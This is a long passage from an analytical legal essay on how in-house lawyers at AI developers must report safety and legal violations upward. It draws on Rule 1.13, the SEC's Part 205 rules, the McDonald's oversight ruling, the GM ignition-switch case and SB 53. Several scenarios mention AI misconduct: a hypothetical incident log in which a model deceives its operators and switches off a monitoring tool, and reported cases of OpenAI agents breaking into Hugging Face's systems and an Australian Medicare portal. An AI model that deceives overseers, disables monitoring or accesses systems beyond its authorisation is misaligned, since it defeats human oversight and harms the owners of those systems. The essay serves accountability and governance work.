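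The State Bar of Arizona does not question whether its example of the assistant who takes home coffee and tea relates to the employment lawyer's work. That slightly favours a broad reading, although staff misconduct is close to an employment lawyer's job.

The phrase excludes much less for a general counsel. Michael Millikin, then general counsel of General Motors, told U.S. senators in 2014 that he was "ultimately responsible for the legal affairs of the company", according to *Senate Hearing 113-715*. For someone with that job, almost any violation of law by the company is related to the representation. The same is true of the only lawyer at a start-up, whatever her title. A deputy who supervises the product lawyers has a narrower job than the general counsel, but it still includes product launches.

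A specialist lawyer who has no duty to report a matter because it is unrelated to her work may still take it to the board if it is important enough. The comment to Rule 1.13 does not limit that permission to matters she works on.

### Part 205 has no such limit

A lawyer covered by Part 205 may have to report evidence that doesn't concern her own work. Suppose securities counsel at a listed developer drafts the disclosures on executive pay. At a budget meeting, she hears a research director say that his team will release a model without the cyber safeguards that the safety framework requires. Rule 1.13(b) may not oblige her to act, because the release has nothing to do with executive pay. But Part 205 requires her to report if the evidence is strong enough and the violation is material.

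An early critique of the rule on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by lawyers, objected to this breadth. In its main example, a litigator is handling a contract dispute for a company when an officer's answer in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) suggests that the company has bribed a foreign official. If Part 205 covers the litigator, she must report the bribe even though it is unrelated to the contract. She would also have to report it if she heard credible evidence from a neighbour who did not work for the company.

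The critic doubted that the litigator would see this as part of her role or be listening for it. The SEC could then punish her over evidence she had been aware of only "in some sense". He acknowledged that the SEC would not ordinarily pursue such a lawyer, but objected to making her depend on its restraint. Everyone would also know that a violation had occurred by the time the SEC examined her conduct, which would make the evidence look more obvious than it had been.

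He also predicted that companies would divide up their legal work. A general counsel might send sensitive matters to lawyers who could argue that Part 205 did not cover them, so fewer lawyers would know what was happening across the company. An AI developer could do this by keeping securities counsel out of safety meetings. That would reduce the number of reports but make it easier for the company to publish something false about its models.

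The best defence of the rule's breadth is that a violation harms investors equally whichever lawyer notices it. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the SEC to make lawyers report violations "by the company or any agent thereof", and it does not mention the lawyer's assignment. The SEC wanted companies to learn of violations early enough to limit the harm to investors. A lawyer who understands what she has heard usually needs only to send a message to the chief legal officer.

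The evidence standard also addresses part of the criticism. A litigator who misses the significance of a technical remark about a model may still have acted reasonably, and a neighbour's remark is often just gossip. Lawyers might still be judged with hindsight, but that is a better reason to judge them fairly than to let them ignore a violation they have recognised.

### What officers must report under the McDonald's decision

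The chief legal officer is a corporate officer and so owes duties that most of the company's lawyers do not. In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), shareholders sued McDonald's former head of human resources, alleging that he had allowed a culture of sexual harassment to develop and had harassed employees himself. Workers had filed coordinated complaints with a federal agency and walked out in 30 cities. A second round of complaints was followed by a strike in ten cities.

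The court allowed the case to continue, holding that officers owe a duty of oversight much like that of directors. Officers must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that give them the information they need. They must also report "red flags" upward and deal with any that fall within their own area. The court defined a red flag as information material to the officer's duties, or that a senior officer or the board would want to have.

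An officer's responsibility for red flags is generally limited to his own area, but the court said that if a red flag is "sufficiently prominent", any officer "might have a duty to report upward about it". The court was firmer about illegality, saying that an officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss the issue as "not in my area".

The court did not need these remarks to decide the case, because harassment was clearly the head of human resources' responsibility. The decision was also a trial court ruling on whether a lawsuit could proceed, so later courts may read the exceptions more narrowly.

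Officers are liable only if they acted in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring a red flag. A general counsel who misreads an evaluation because she is overworked has not breached this duty. The board also normally controls any claim against an officer, because the claim belongs to the company. *New McDonald's Opinion Provides Directors a Playbook for Responding to "Red Flags"* (Zalka, Pooler and Glasser, 2023) discusses a second ruling just over a month later, in which the court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings.

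#### The general counsel of an AI developer

The court used the chief legal officer as an example. She is responsible for legal oversight and must make a good-faith effort to set up reasonable information systems for it. At a large developer subject to SB 53, compliance with the safety framework is a legal matter, so she needs systems that show when a model has crossed a threshold and whether the required safeguards are ready. She could ask the safety team to send every such result to a named lawyer, who would tell her about any launch that might violate the framework.

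In the invented case, the general counsel can't justify ignoring the biology result by saying that safety belongs to the research department. A planned launch that would breach SB 53 falls within her own area. Even if it did not, the court's remark about illegality would cover credible information that the company was going ahead with the launch.

A danger that breaks no law is harder to classify. Suppose the executives properly remove the biology rule from the framework and announce a lawful launch. The legal department then has no violation to address, and the board may have made the head of research responsible for safety. But a credible finding that a model helps novices build a biological weapon is surely prominent, and most directors would want to hear about it. The McDonald's decision therefore gives the general counsel a reason to tell the board even where Rule 1.13(b) does not require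 it. She does not clearly have a duty to do so, because the court said only that an officer "might" have one.

The decision is less clear about lawyers below the general counsel. Mintz's *Delaware Court of Chancery Extends the Fiduciary Duty of Oversight* (2023) notes that the court did not specify which officers owe the duty, but infers that all of them do. The court described officers as reporting to "senior officers or to the board", which suggests the duty covers junior officers. A deputy general counsel may be an officer if the company's bylaws or board made her one, while a product lawyer is usually just an employee.

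Employees also have a duty to report. The court based its ruling partly on agency law, which requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on information relevant to the work entrusted to her. An ordinary product lawyer is also the company's agent, so she probably has to tell it relevant information about her own launch.

### The General Motors ignition switch

At General Motors, warnings about a defect passed through the legal department for years without reaching the general counsel. The company sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. If the switch slipped from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not open in a crash. By June 2014, the defect had been linked to at least 13 deaths (Insurance Journal, 2014).

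General Motors asked Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He presented his findings to the board in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). He later summarised them for a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), saying his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents.

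#### What the engineers and lawyers knew

One engineer had approved a switch far below the company's own specification. In 2004 and 2005, other engineers knew that the cars stalled but did not treat this as a safety problem, because they did not understand that the airbags would fail too. So they debated in committee whether a repair was worth the cost. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. For years, investigators could not explain why newer cars had so many fewer of these accidents.

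The lawyers learned of the problem through crash claims. Valukas found that they began seeing accidents and claims related to the switch in early 2006, according to an article in ACC Docket, the magazine of the Association of Corporate Counsel. One group of lawyers handled safety and another handled product liability lawsuits, and members of both sat on committees that decided which cases to settle. Some thought they were also meant to look for patterns that might reveal a safety problem, but others did not.

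People outside the company understood the defect sooner. In October 2006 a Cobalt in Wisconsin lost power and crashed, killing two young women. A state police officer concluded that the ignition had slipped into the Accessory position and disabled the airbags. Senator Tammy Baldwin told the hearing that the officer sent his report to the federal safety regulator and that General Motors later received it, but that neither the regulator nor the company acted.

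By 2011, staff at General Motors knew that Cobalt airbags were repeatedly failing to open and that the ignition switch might be the cause. The company's outside lawyers warned that it could face punitive damages for leaving the problem unresolved for so long. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and showed that they differed. General Motors took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

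#### What did not reach the general counsel

Some of the company's lawyers asked why there had been no recall. An essay on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports that they were told the engineering department was "acutely aware" of the issue and doing everything it could. One junior lawyer got the "vibe" that they had done all they could. The lawyers kept handling the cases as usual and did not alert the general counsel.

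Millikin testified that he first learned of the defect in early February 2014 and that he would have acted sooner if he had known. GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014).

Critics disputed parts of this account. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) accused Valukas of leaving out material showing that top management regarded stalling as a safety defect. ABA Journal's *GM's legal department is reportedly scrutinized in internal probe* cites a New York Times report that senior officials, particularly in the legal department that Millikin led, had acted with growing urgency over the previous year. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal accused GM's lawyers of enabling a cover-up and even fraud. Valukas's firm,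 Jenner & Block, was also GM's outside counsel. His account is more persuasive on how information got lost at lower levels of the company than on what senior executives knew.

The article in ACC Docket defends the lawyers, arguing that the pattern in the claims was much clearer in hindsight. It gives a hypothetical example in which yearly ignition claims run 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10 and 12, while claims about many other parts also rise and fall. The point is fair, since few lawyers could spot such a trend without a statistician. The defence is weaker for the period after 2011, when staff already suspected the switch and outside counsel had warned of punitive damages.

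The article also notes that the company's written escalation policy covered violations of law, while the duty to raise safety issues seems to have rested on custom. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, because a policy that covers only violations gives lawyers no instructions about a dangerous model that may be legal.

Rule 1.13(b) covers only matters related to the lawyer's representation, but that limit would not have excused the litigators, because the defect was the subject of their cases. They would have had a better argument that they lacked the knowledge the rule requires, since a lawyer who has heard that engineers are working on a problem may not know that the company is breaking the law by delaying a recall. General Motors later paid a $35 million civil penalty for its delay.

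#### What changed

After the report, Millikin ordered his staff to bring him every case involving a death or serious injury before settlement or trial, so that he could look for unresolved engineering problems. He made a senior lawyer the chief legal adviser to the new head of vehicle safety and gave that lawyer direct access to him. He also reorganised the department so that lawyers would share information about emerging trends. The chief executive, Mary Barra, urged workers to report problems to their supervisors and to come directly to her if they were not satisfied with the response, according to ABA Journal.

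The rule on death and injury cases is probably the most useful for an AI developer to copy, because it does not depend on a junior lawyer recognising a pattern or being brave enough to raise it. A developer could require its lawyers to send the general counsel every claim that a model contributed to a death, along with every evaluation result above a threshold. If there were hundreds of such claims, she would need staff to sort them, but she would at least decide how they did it.

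### Five situations

Suppose the developer is a listed Delaware company subject to all of SB 53. Part 205 does not cover the lawyers below unless stated otherwise. Rule 1.13(b) requires a report only if its other elements are also met, including likely substantial injury to the company.

#### An employment lawyer hears a departing researcher's warning

A researcher who is negotiating his severance tells an in-house lawyer that a model has crossed the biology threshold and that the head of product will release it without the promised safeguards.

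A departing employee's word about the launch probably does not, on its own, give the lawyer handling his departure the knowledge that Rule 1.13(b) requires. If he shows her an email in which the head of product says the same thing, she has much better grounds for knowing, but the launch must also relate to her work. It probably does if he says his manager forced him out for objecting to it, because the legality of the launch then affects the claim she is settling. In that case, she must report if the other elements are present. If he is leaving for a better salary and mentions the launch in passing, she probably has no duty to report.

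In either case, she should tell the chief legal officer that day. The company should ask the researcher for details while he can still point to the relevant files. Settling his claim would deal with his departure but not with the launch.

#### A litigator finds an evaluation in discovery

The company is defending a copyright lawsuit over its training data. A litigator reviewing the company's documents to decide which to hand over finds the biology evaluation and a message from the head of product saying he will launch without the safeguards.

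She found them in the course of her work, but Rule 1.13(b) probably does not require a report, because the *matter* must relate to the representation and a biology launch has little to do with copyright. It would be different if she were defending a claim that the model had helped someone commit a poisoning, since the launch would then relate directly to her case, as the ignition switch did for the lawyers at General Motors.

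If she were also answering an SEC subpoena for the company, Part 205 would cover her, and she would have to report sufficiently strong evidence of a material violation even if she had found it in the copyright files. This case resembles the critic's example of the litigator at the deposition.

Even if she has no duty to report, she should send the documents to the chief legal officer. Nothing prevents this if they come from her own company's files. If the other side produced them, she should check the court's confidentiality order first, because it may limit who else in the company can read them.

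#### A privacy lawyer reads an incident log

An in-house lawyer reads the log of problems across the company's systems to decide whether the company must notify anyone of a personal data leak. According to one entry, a model deceived its operators during ordinary use and switched off a monitoring tool. The incident exposed no personal data.

If she advises only on privacy, the entry probably falls outside her representation. If the company relies on her to identify every incident that it must report to a regulator, the entry is part of her job. She would then have to check whether it is a critical safety incident under SB 53. If it is, and she knows that a manager has decided not to report it, that decision could be a violation that she must raise internally.

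Under either job description, it is prudent for her to forward the entry immediately to whoever handles SB 53 reports and confirm that they received it. SB 53's reporting deadline can be as short as 24 hours, so the entry should not wait for the next monthly review.

#### A product lawyer learns of a danger in another team's model

An in-house lawyer advises the team that makes a coding assistant. In a shared document, she reads that another team plans to release a biology model without its required safeguards.

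If the two products use different models, the lawyer can reasonably conclude that the other team's plan is unrelated to her representation. She cannot conclude this if both products use the same underlying model, because the missing safeguards may affect her own product too. She also has a closer connection to the plan if she helped write the safety framework that the other team intends to violate. In either of these last two cases, Rule 1.13(b) may require her to act.

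Otherwise she should tell the other team's lawyer and ask whether the chief legal officer knows. "We're aware of it" isn't enough, as the lawyers at General Motors discovered, so she should also find out who is responsible for the decision and when the launch will happen. If she can't get a clear answer, she should contact the chief legal officer herself.

#### A model has no product team

Researchers use a powerful model only inside the company, to write code and run experiments. It has no launch date or customers, so nobody has assigned it a lawyer. The research director is running it without the controls that the safety framework requires for extensive internal use.

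The general counsel's representation covers the breach because she is responsible for all of the company's legal affairs. If she knows about the breach and it is likely to cause the company substantial injury, she must act under Rule 1.13(b). Her duty as an officer may also apply if she deliberately arranged to hear only about products for sale. The breach is less closely related to the work of a lawyer who negotiates the research department's computing contracts, unless one of those contracts requires the missing controls. That lawyer should still tell the general counsel about any breach she learns of.

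The company should assign a lawyer to every model that could cross one of its thresholds, whether or not it plans to release the model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were being tested at the time, so a review that started only at product launch would have come too late.

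## Reporting upward and judging the response

A lawyer with evidence to report must decide whom to tell, how quickly, and when she has done enough. Part 205 sets out the steps, while Rule 1.13(b) leaves most of these decisions to her.

Suppose again that the developer in the invented case has listed its shares. Its securities counsel, whom Part 205 covers, receives an email in which the head of product says he will launch in ten days without the promised biology safeguards. Assume the evidence is strong enough to report and the violation is material.

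### The first report

Counsel must report the evidence "forthwith" to the chief legal officer, either alone or together with the chief executive. Telling only the chief executive is not enough. Part 205 does not define "forthwith", which in ordinary legal usage means without delay. Counsel can take an hour to make sure she has read the email correctly, but she should not spend a week investigating, because that is the chief legal officer's job.

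The SEC defines "report" as making the evidence known "directly", whether in person, by telephone, electronically or in writing. A phone call to the chief legal officer therefore counts as a report, but a comment in the launch file that the chief legal officer might read later does not. An entry in a safety portal that reaches the legal department only if somebody forwards it probably doesn't count either.

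The chief legal officer must then make whatever inquiry seems reasonably appropriate. Here that would mean reading the safety framework, finding out which safeguards are ready and asking the head of product what he intends. If the chief legal officer determines that there is no violation, they must tell counsel and explain the basis for that conclusion. Unless the chief legal officer reasonably believes there is no violation, they must take "all reasonable steps" to get the company to respond appropriately, and tell counsel about those steps.

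The SEC's first draft would have required the chief legal officer to "ensure" an appropriate response. Charles Schwab, a brokerage, objected that general counsel usually cannot discipline employees outside their own departments or impose new procedures on business units. The final wording, which requires "all reasonable steps," reflects that limit. The general counsel of an AI developer may have no power to cancel a launch but can take the matter to the chief executive and the board, so one disapproving email to the head of product would not be enough.

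The chief legal officer may ask another lawyer to investigate. That lawyer has no duty to report further up if two conditions are met. He must give his findings to the chief legal officer, and the chief legal officer must pass them to the board or a suitable committee unless both lawyers reasonably believe there is no violation. The second condition makes it harder for the chief legal officer to suppress damaging findings.

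### Three kinds of appropriate response

Counsel need do nothing more under Part 205 once she reasonably believes that she has received an appropriate and timely response. The response must lead her to believe one of three things:

1. No material violation has occurred, is under way or is about to occur.
2. The company has adopted appropriate remedies. These must stop a continuing violation, prevent a future one, or address a past one and make it less likely to happen again.
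3. With the consent of the board or a suitable committee, the company has had a lawyer review the evidence. It has then either substantially carried out the lawyer's recommendations or received advice that the lawyer can assert a "colorable defense" in a related investigation or proceeding.

There is no violation if the chief legal officer shows that every safeguard went live on Monday. If the head of product instead postpones the launch, the company has adopted a remedy. The company does not always have to finish the work before it responds to the report, because the SEC allows a reasonable time to complete remedies already under way. If the model had already gone on sale, a promise to do better in future would not be enough. The company might have to withdraw the model or correct what it had told investors, and the SEC also expects it to consider whether it can compensate those it harmed.

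A colorable defence is an argument that a lawyer can properly make to a tribunal, even if it will probably lose. Commenters worried that lawyers could not defend a company vigorously if they also had to report its weaknesses up the ladder. The SEC accepted this concern, but required the board's consent so that a chief legal officer could not end the matter by hiring someone to find a weak defence.

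This kind of response is poorly suited to a planned launch, because the definition of an appropriate response concerns defending the company in an investigation or proceeding, and the SEC stressed that a company has no right to use a lawyer to plan further violations. Suppose an outside lawyer advises the board that the framework's phrase "appropriate safeguards" could arguably mean only half the safeguards the safety team wanted. Read literally, the definition might let the company treat that advice as an appropriate response and launch next week, but counsel should accept the argument only if it persuades her that the launch would be lawful.

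### Why a bare assurance is not enough

Many practitioners wanted a reporting lawyer to be able to rely on the chief legal officer's response. A section of the District of Columbia Bar proposed that she could stop once the chief legal officer claimed to have carried out the required duties, unless she was reasonably certain that the claim was untrue. The American Bar Association would have let her rely on any reasonable judgement by the chief legal officer, even if she disagreed with it. There is a good practical case for such reliance, since the reporting lawyer may have seen only a few of the relevant documents and cannot repeat the investigation.

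The SEC replied that an assurance is relevant but "cannot be dispositive". Otherwise the chief legal officer could answer every report by writing "there is no material violation" without investigating. A lawyer judging the response can weigh the strength of the evidence, the severity of the apparent violation and the scope of the investigation. Counsel therefore has good reason to expect a fuller answer about a possible biological weapon than about a late filing.

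If the head of product announces in an email what he will do, "We've looked into this and there's no issue" is a poor response to that email. A much better one would say that the head of safety confirmed yesterday that all four safeguards work on the release version, and attach the test results. Counsel does not have to repeat those tests, because she may rely on factual statements and legal conclusions from people a reasonable lawyer would rely on. "Outside counsel is reviewing it" shows only that the company has started to respond.

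Covington & Burling, a law firm, warned that many inquiries would be inconclusive. For example, the head of product might claim that his email was a joke, with nothing in the files to confirm or contradict him. To "reasonably believe" something under Part 205, a lawyer must actually believe it, and her belief must not be unreasonable. If she thinks the head of product is lying, she cannot drop the matter just because another careful lawyer might have believed him.

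### Going to the directors

If counsel does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must report the evidence to the board's audit committee. If the company has no audit committee, she must report it to another committee made up entirely of directors who are not company employees. If there is no such committee, she must report it to the full board.

Part 205 sets no fixed deadline for a response. An inquiry into a misleading statement made last year might reasonably take a month, but if launch is ten days away, an answer promised in twelve days comes too late. If counsel is also dissatisfied with the directors' response, she must explain why to the directors, the chief legal officer and the chief executive.

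Counsel may, but need not, go straight to the directors if she reasonably believes that reporting to the chief legal officer and the chief executive would be futile. Reporting to both officers must seem futile, so a hostile chief executive is not enough. If the chief executive ordered the launch and the chief legal officer knows nothing about it, counsel should tell the chief legal officer. If the chief legal officer replied to the order with "agreed, keep this off the board's agenda", counsel can go directly to the audit committee.

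### How Rule 1.13(b) differs

Under Rule 1.13(b), a lawyer need not refer a violation upward if she reasonably believes the company's best interest does not require it. The North Carolina State Bar's comment directs her to consider how serious the violation and its consequences are, how much responsibility the person involved has, and what seems to motivate him.

The product team's lawyer may be able to resolve the problem by talking to the head of product. Suppose he honestly thought the framework did not apply to a limited preview. She shows him that it does, and he postpones the preview. Under the comment, she can reasonably conclude that nobody else needs to review the matter. If he goes ahead against her advice, she must take the matter to someone above him. If it is serious or urgent enough, she may have to do so before speaking to him.

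Securities counsel has less freedom under Part 205. If the head of product corrects his mistake in the conversation where she learns of it, she may never have had evidence that a violation was about to occur, but if he corrects it two days later, she should already have reported it. A short email to the chief legal officer describing the plan and the correction avoids any argument about whether the duty to report arose before the correction.

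Rule 1.13(b) also does not specify who must receive the report. The lawyer could go to the manager of the head of product, the chief legal officer or, if the circumstances warrant it, the board, and she should choose someone with the power to stop the launch. Nobody has to give her a reasoned answer, and the rule does not define an adequate one. If the manager writes back "noted", she has to decide whether the company's interest requires her to go higher, which it almost certainly does with ten days left and a serious breach planned.

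This flexibility suits innocent mistakes, but a lawyer under pressure may be tempted to report no higher than a sympathetic manager. The SEC's draft of Part 205 contained a similar duty to act in the best interest of the issuer and its shareholders. The agency removed it, partly because managers normally choose a company's objectives, even unwise ones, and partly because shareholders might have used the wording to sue lawyers.

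### Junior and supervising lawyers

Most in-house lawyers report to another lawyer. Under section 205.5, a "subordinate attorney" satisfies her reporting duty by telling her supervising attorney about the evidence, and section 205.4 then makes the supervisor responsible for reporting it. The supervisor must direct her work on the relevant matter, so a junior lawyer drafting an annual report should tell the colleague directing that work rather than a senior litigator who doesn't supervise it.

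A lawyer working directly under the chief legal officer on a matter before the SEC does not count as a subordinate. The SEC gives the example of a deputy general counsel, who must judge the chief legal officer's response and go to the directors if it is inadequate.

The text also refers to evidence that the subordinate learned of "in appearing and practicing before the Commission". A junior securities lawyer who hears about the biology launch at an unrelated budget meeting may therefore have a duty to report it that she cannot satisfy by telling only her supervisor. The SEC does not discuss this possibility in its release. She can avoid the problem by copying the chief legal officer on her message.

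A subordinate lawyer must follow Part 205 even if she is told to stay silent. If she reasonably believes that her supervisor has failed to comply, she may report the matter up the ladder herself, but section 205.5 does not clearly require her to. Supervisors must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers they direct follow Part 205.

State rules divide responsibility differently. Rule 5.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules requires managing and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that those under them follow the professional rules. A supervisor can be responsible for a subordinate's violation if he knowingly ratifies it or fails to prevent it when he could. Under Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer remains bound by the rules even when following orders, but does not violate them by accepting a supervisor's reasonable resolution of an arguable question of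 professional duty.

Telling a supervisor is therefore often enough under Rule 1.13(b) when the answer is uncertain. If the framework requires "appropriate" safeguards and the supervisor reads it and reasonably concludes that the launch complies, the junior lawyer can accept that view. She cannot accept an instruction to delete the email and forget about it when the framework plainly forbids the launch. She should also find out whether the supervisor passed the matter on, because the supervisor may have no authority over the head of product.

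### Qualified legal compliance committees

A company can offer its lawyers a different route by setting up a qualified legal compliance committee. The committee needs at least one member of the audit committee and at least two other directors whom the company does not employ. An existing committee, such as the audit committee, can serve as this committee if it meets all the requirements.

The committee must have written procedures for receiving, keeping and considering reports confidentially. The board must give it authority to decide whether to investigate, to hire experts and to recommend a response by majority vote. It cannot force the board to follow its recommendation, but it can notify the SEC if the company fails to do so in any material respect.

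A lawyer who reports to the committee has satisfied Part 205 and does not have to judge the company's response. The chief legal officer may also refer a report to the committee instead of making an inquiry, but must tell the reporting lawyer about the referral. In both cases, the committee must have existed before the report, so that a company cannot form a friendly one in response.

The committee's power to hire experts would be especially useful at an AI developer, where three directors may know little about biology evaluations. The drawback of reporting to the committee is that the lawyer who understands the evidence best can then stop following what happens to it. Even if the committee doesn't meet until a week after the launch, she has complied with Part 205. But she may have a continuing duty under Rule 1.13(b), so she should tell the committee the launch date and ask when it will act.

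The SEC encouraged companies to create these committees but rejected a proposal to make them compulsory.

### Would the developers' safety bodies qualify?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee probably would not qualify in its current form. The question is hypothetical because OpenAI is not an issuer, but it would matter if its commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC, went public. The committee's members would then have to be directors of that company.

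Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He is only a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, so he would not count towards the three directors the rule requires. Even if other committee members sit on both boards, the commercial company's board would still have to establish the committee for this purpose and give it the necessary powers and written procedures, because a mandate from the nonprofit's board to oversee safety would not meet that requirement.

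Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, does not qualify either. It is independent of management, but it is not a committee of the board. Anthropic's audit committee could take on the role if the board gave it the required powers and procedures. The company's lawyers should check the committee's charter before they have something to report.

The internal body that approves safety cases at Google DeepMind would not qualify unless it were also a properly constituted committee of Alphabet's directors. Alphabet is the issuer, so a committee of DeepMind executives fails the membership test regardless of their AI expertise.

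These bodies may still be the right place to raise a safety concern. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers make a senior employee responsible for responding to outside evaluators' findings. They also recommend sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. Such a body may understand a biology result better than an audit committee does. A lawyer covered by Part 205 can send the evidence there as well as to the chief legal officer, provided she shares it only with people authorised to receive it.

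### Safety channels and the White House accord

Employees can use SB 53's anonymous internal channel to report violations of the Act's developer rules and dangers to the public, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share reports with its officers and directors each quarter.

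Those intervals are too long for a launch ten days away, but the channel is still valuable for an employee who fears his manager. A company can also always pass a report on sooner. *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Gray and Noveroske, 2026), written by two practitioners, recommends that companies have written escalation procedures and that the general counsel review every critical safety incident report.

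A lawyer whose job includes assessing such incidents may also be able to use the anonymous channel. But an anonymous report does not put the evidence directly before the chief legal officer, who also would not know which lawyer to respond to.

According to Associated Press, the accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories. The accord is voluntary, so failing to set up the committee would not in itself break the law. A company that does set one up could choose directors who meet the SEC's membership test and give them the required procedures, so that the same committee also met the SEC's requirements.

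| Where the concern goes | Who must respond | Does this satisfy Part 205? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief legal officer | The chief legal officer must inquire and answer the lawyer | Yes, if the response is appropriate and timely |
| Qualified legal compliance committee | The committee must deal with the report | Yes, and the lawyer need not judge the response |
| Company safety channel | Depends on company policy | No, unless it takes the evidence directly to someone who can receive a report under the rule |
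| SB 53's anonymous channel | The company must send monthly updates | Not on its own |
| Board committee under the accord | Depends on how the company sets it up | Only if it is also a committee that can receive a report under the rule |

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved public and non-public data from the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company notified the Australian government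 on 10 September.

The agent therefore gained access up to 54 days before the security team recorded it, and the company took at least another 29 days to notify the government. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated statistics rather than individual medical histories. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and criticised the delay.

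None of these dates shows when OpenAI's lawyers learned of the breach. If the security team did not tell them in August, they had nothing to report then. Part 205 probably did not apply to OpenAI, but imagining the same timeline at a listed developer shows how the duty would work.

Suppose securities counsel at that developer read the security team's record on 12 August. She would first have to identify a possible violation of US law. A false statement to US investors that the company's agents had never escaped its controls might qualify, but an Australian computer-crime offence would not be enough on its own. If the record was strong enough evidence of a material violation, she would have to tell the chief legal officer that day or very soon afterwards. Waiting until 10 September would not be reporting "forthwith", even if the company needed those weeks to work out what the agent had done.

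As with the Hugging Face attack, the completed break-in alone would not trigger the duty to report under Rule 1.13(b), but a decision in August to withhold a legally required notice could. It is not clear that the law required OpenAI to give notice. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the company's disclosures to an Australian parliamentary inquiry as "voluntary actions". A lawyer who knew about the breach could still have taken it to the board, since an AI agent breaking into a foreign government's system is important enough to justify that.

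SB 53's deadline of 15 days from discovery would also apply if an incident like this counted as a critical safety incident, though the Medicare breach probably did not. Gray and Noveroske point out that the Act does not define "discover" and advise companies to decide in advance what it means. If the 15 days ran from the security team's record of 12 August, the deadline would have been 27 August.

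Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox for cybersecurity tips, where nobody at the agency dealt with it for almost 36 hours. A lawyer who sends her report to a shared legal inbox risks the same delay. She should send it to the chief legal officer by name and confirm that it arrived.

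The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. KBC adds that OpenAI monitors training in real time and told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. At a listed developer, measures like these could be part of an appropriate response, because they address the past incident and make another less likely. Counsel would still need some evidence that the monitoring worked before relying on it.

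## Disclosure outside the company, retaliation and discipline

Suppose counsel's report about the launch reaches the board, and the directors vote to release the model on the planned date without the promised biology safeguards. She then has no higher authority inside the company to report to. Whether she may tell anyone outside it depends on which state's rules bind her, and on whether the launch threatens the company, its investors or the public.

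### Disclosure to protect the company

The American Bar Association's version of Rule 1.13(c) lets a lawyer reveal client information if the company's highest authority insists on conduct that is "clearly a violation of law", or fails to address it properly and in time. The lawyer must also reasonably believe that the violation is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially. She may reveal only what she reasonably believes is necessary to prevent that injury.

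Disclosure outside the company therefore requires a clearer violation and a more certain injury than reporting up does. If the framework calls for "appropriate" safeguards and the directors can reasonably argue that theirs qualify, the launch is not clearly a violation, and paragraph (c) does not let counsel disclose it.

The rule permits disclosure only to protect the company. Telling California's attorney general about the launch might stop the release and save the company from years of lawsuits, but it might also start the investigation that harms the company most. If counsel expected disclosure to hurt the company more than silence would, she would struggle to defend it under this rule, no matter how many people outside the company it protected.

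Paragraph (d) removes paragraph (c)'s permission to reveal information when a lawyer learns it while investigating an alleged violation for the company, or defending the company against a claim based on one. The lawyers defending OpenAI against California's lawsuit could not use paragraph (c) to reveal what they learn in that work.

### Disclosure to prevent death

The model confidentiality rule, Rule 1.6, has a separate exception for danger to people. A lawyer may reveal what she reasonably believes necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The exception doesn't require a violation of law or injury to the company, so it can apply to a lawful launch.

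The comment gives the example of a client that has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if there is a present and substantial risk that people who drink the water will develop a life-threatening disease. A dangerous model is different because nobody dies unless an attacker gets access to it, decides to use it and succeeds. A single positive evaluation of an unreleased model therefore probably does not satisfy the exception. Evidence from the company's monitoring that a customer is now using the model to grow a pathogen almost certainly does. Even then, the lawyer may reveal only what is needed to prevent the harm, so she should tell the authorities about the customer and not publish the evaluation.

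States have changed this exception more than almost any other part of the rules:

| Rules | May or must disclose | What the disclosure must be meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association model | May | Reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm |
| California | May | A criminal act likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm |
| Arizona | Must | A crime by the client likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm |
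| New Jersey | Must, to the proper authorities | A criminal, illegal or fraudulent act, by the client or anyone else, likely to cause death, substantial bodily harm or substantial financial injury |
| Illinois and Washington | Must | Reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm |

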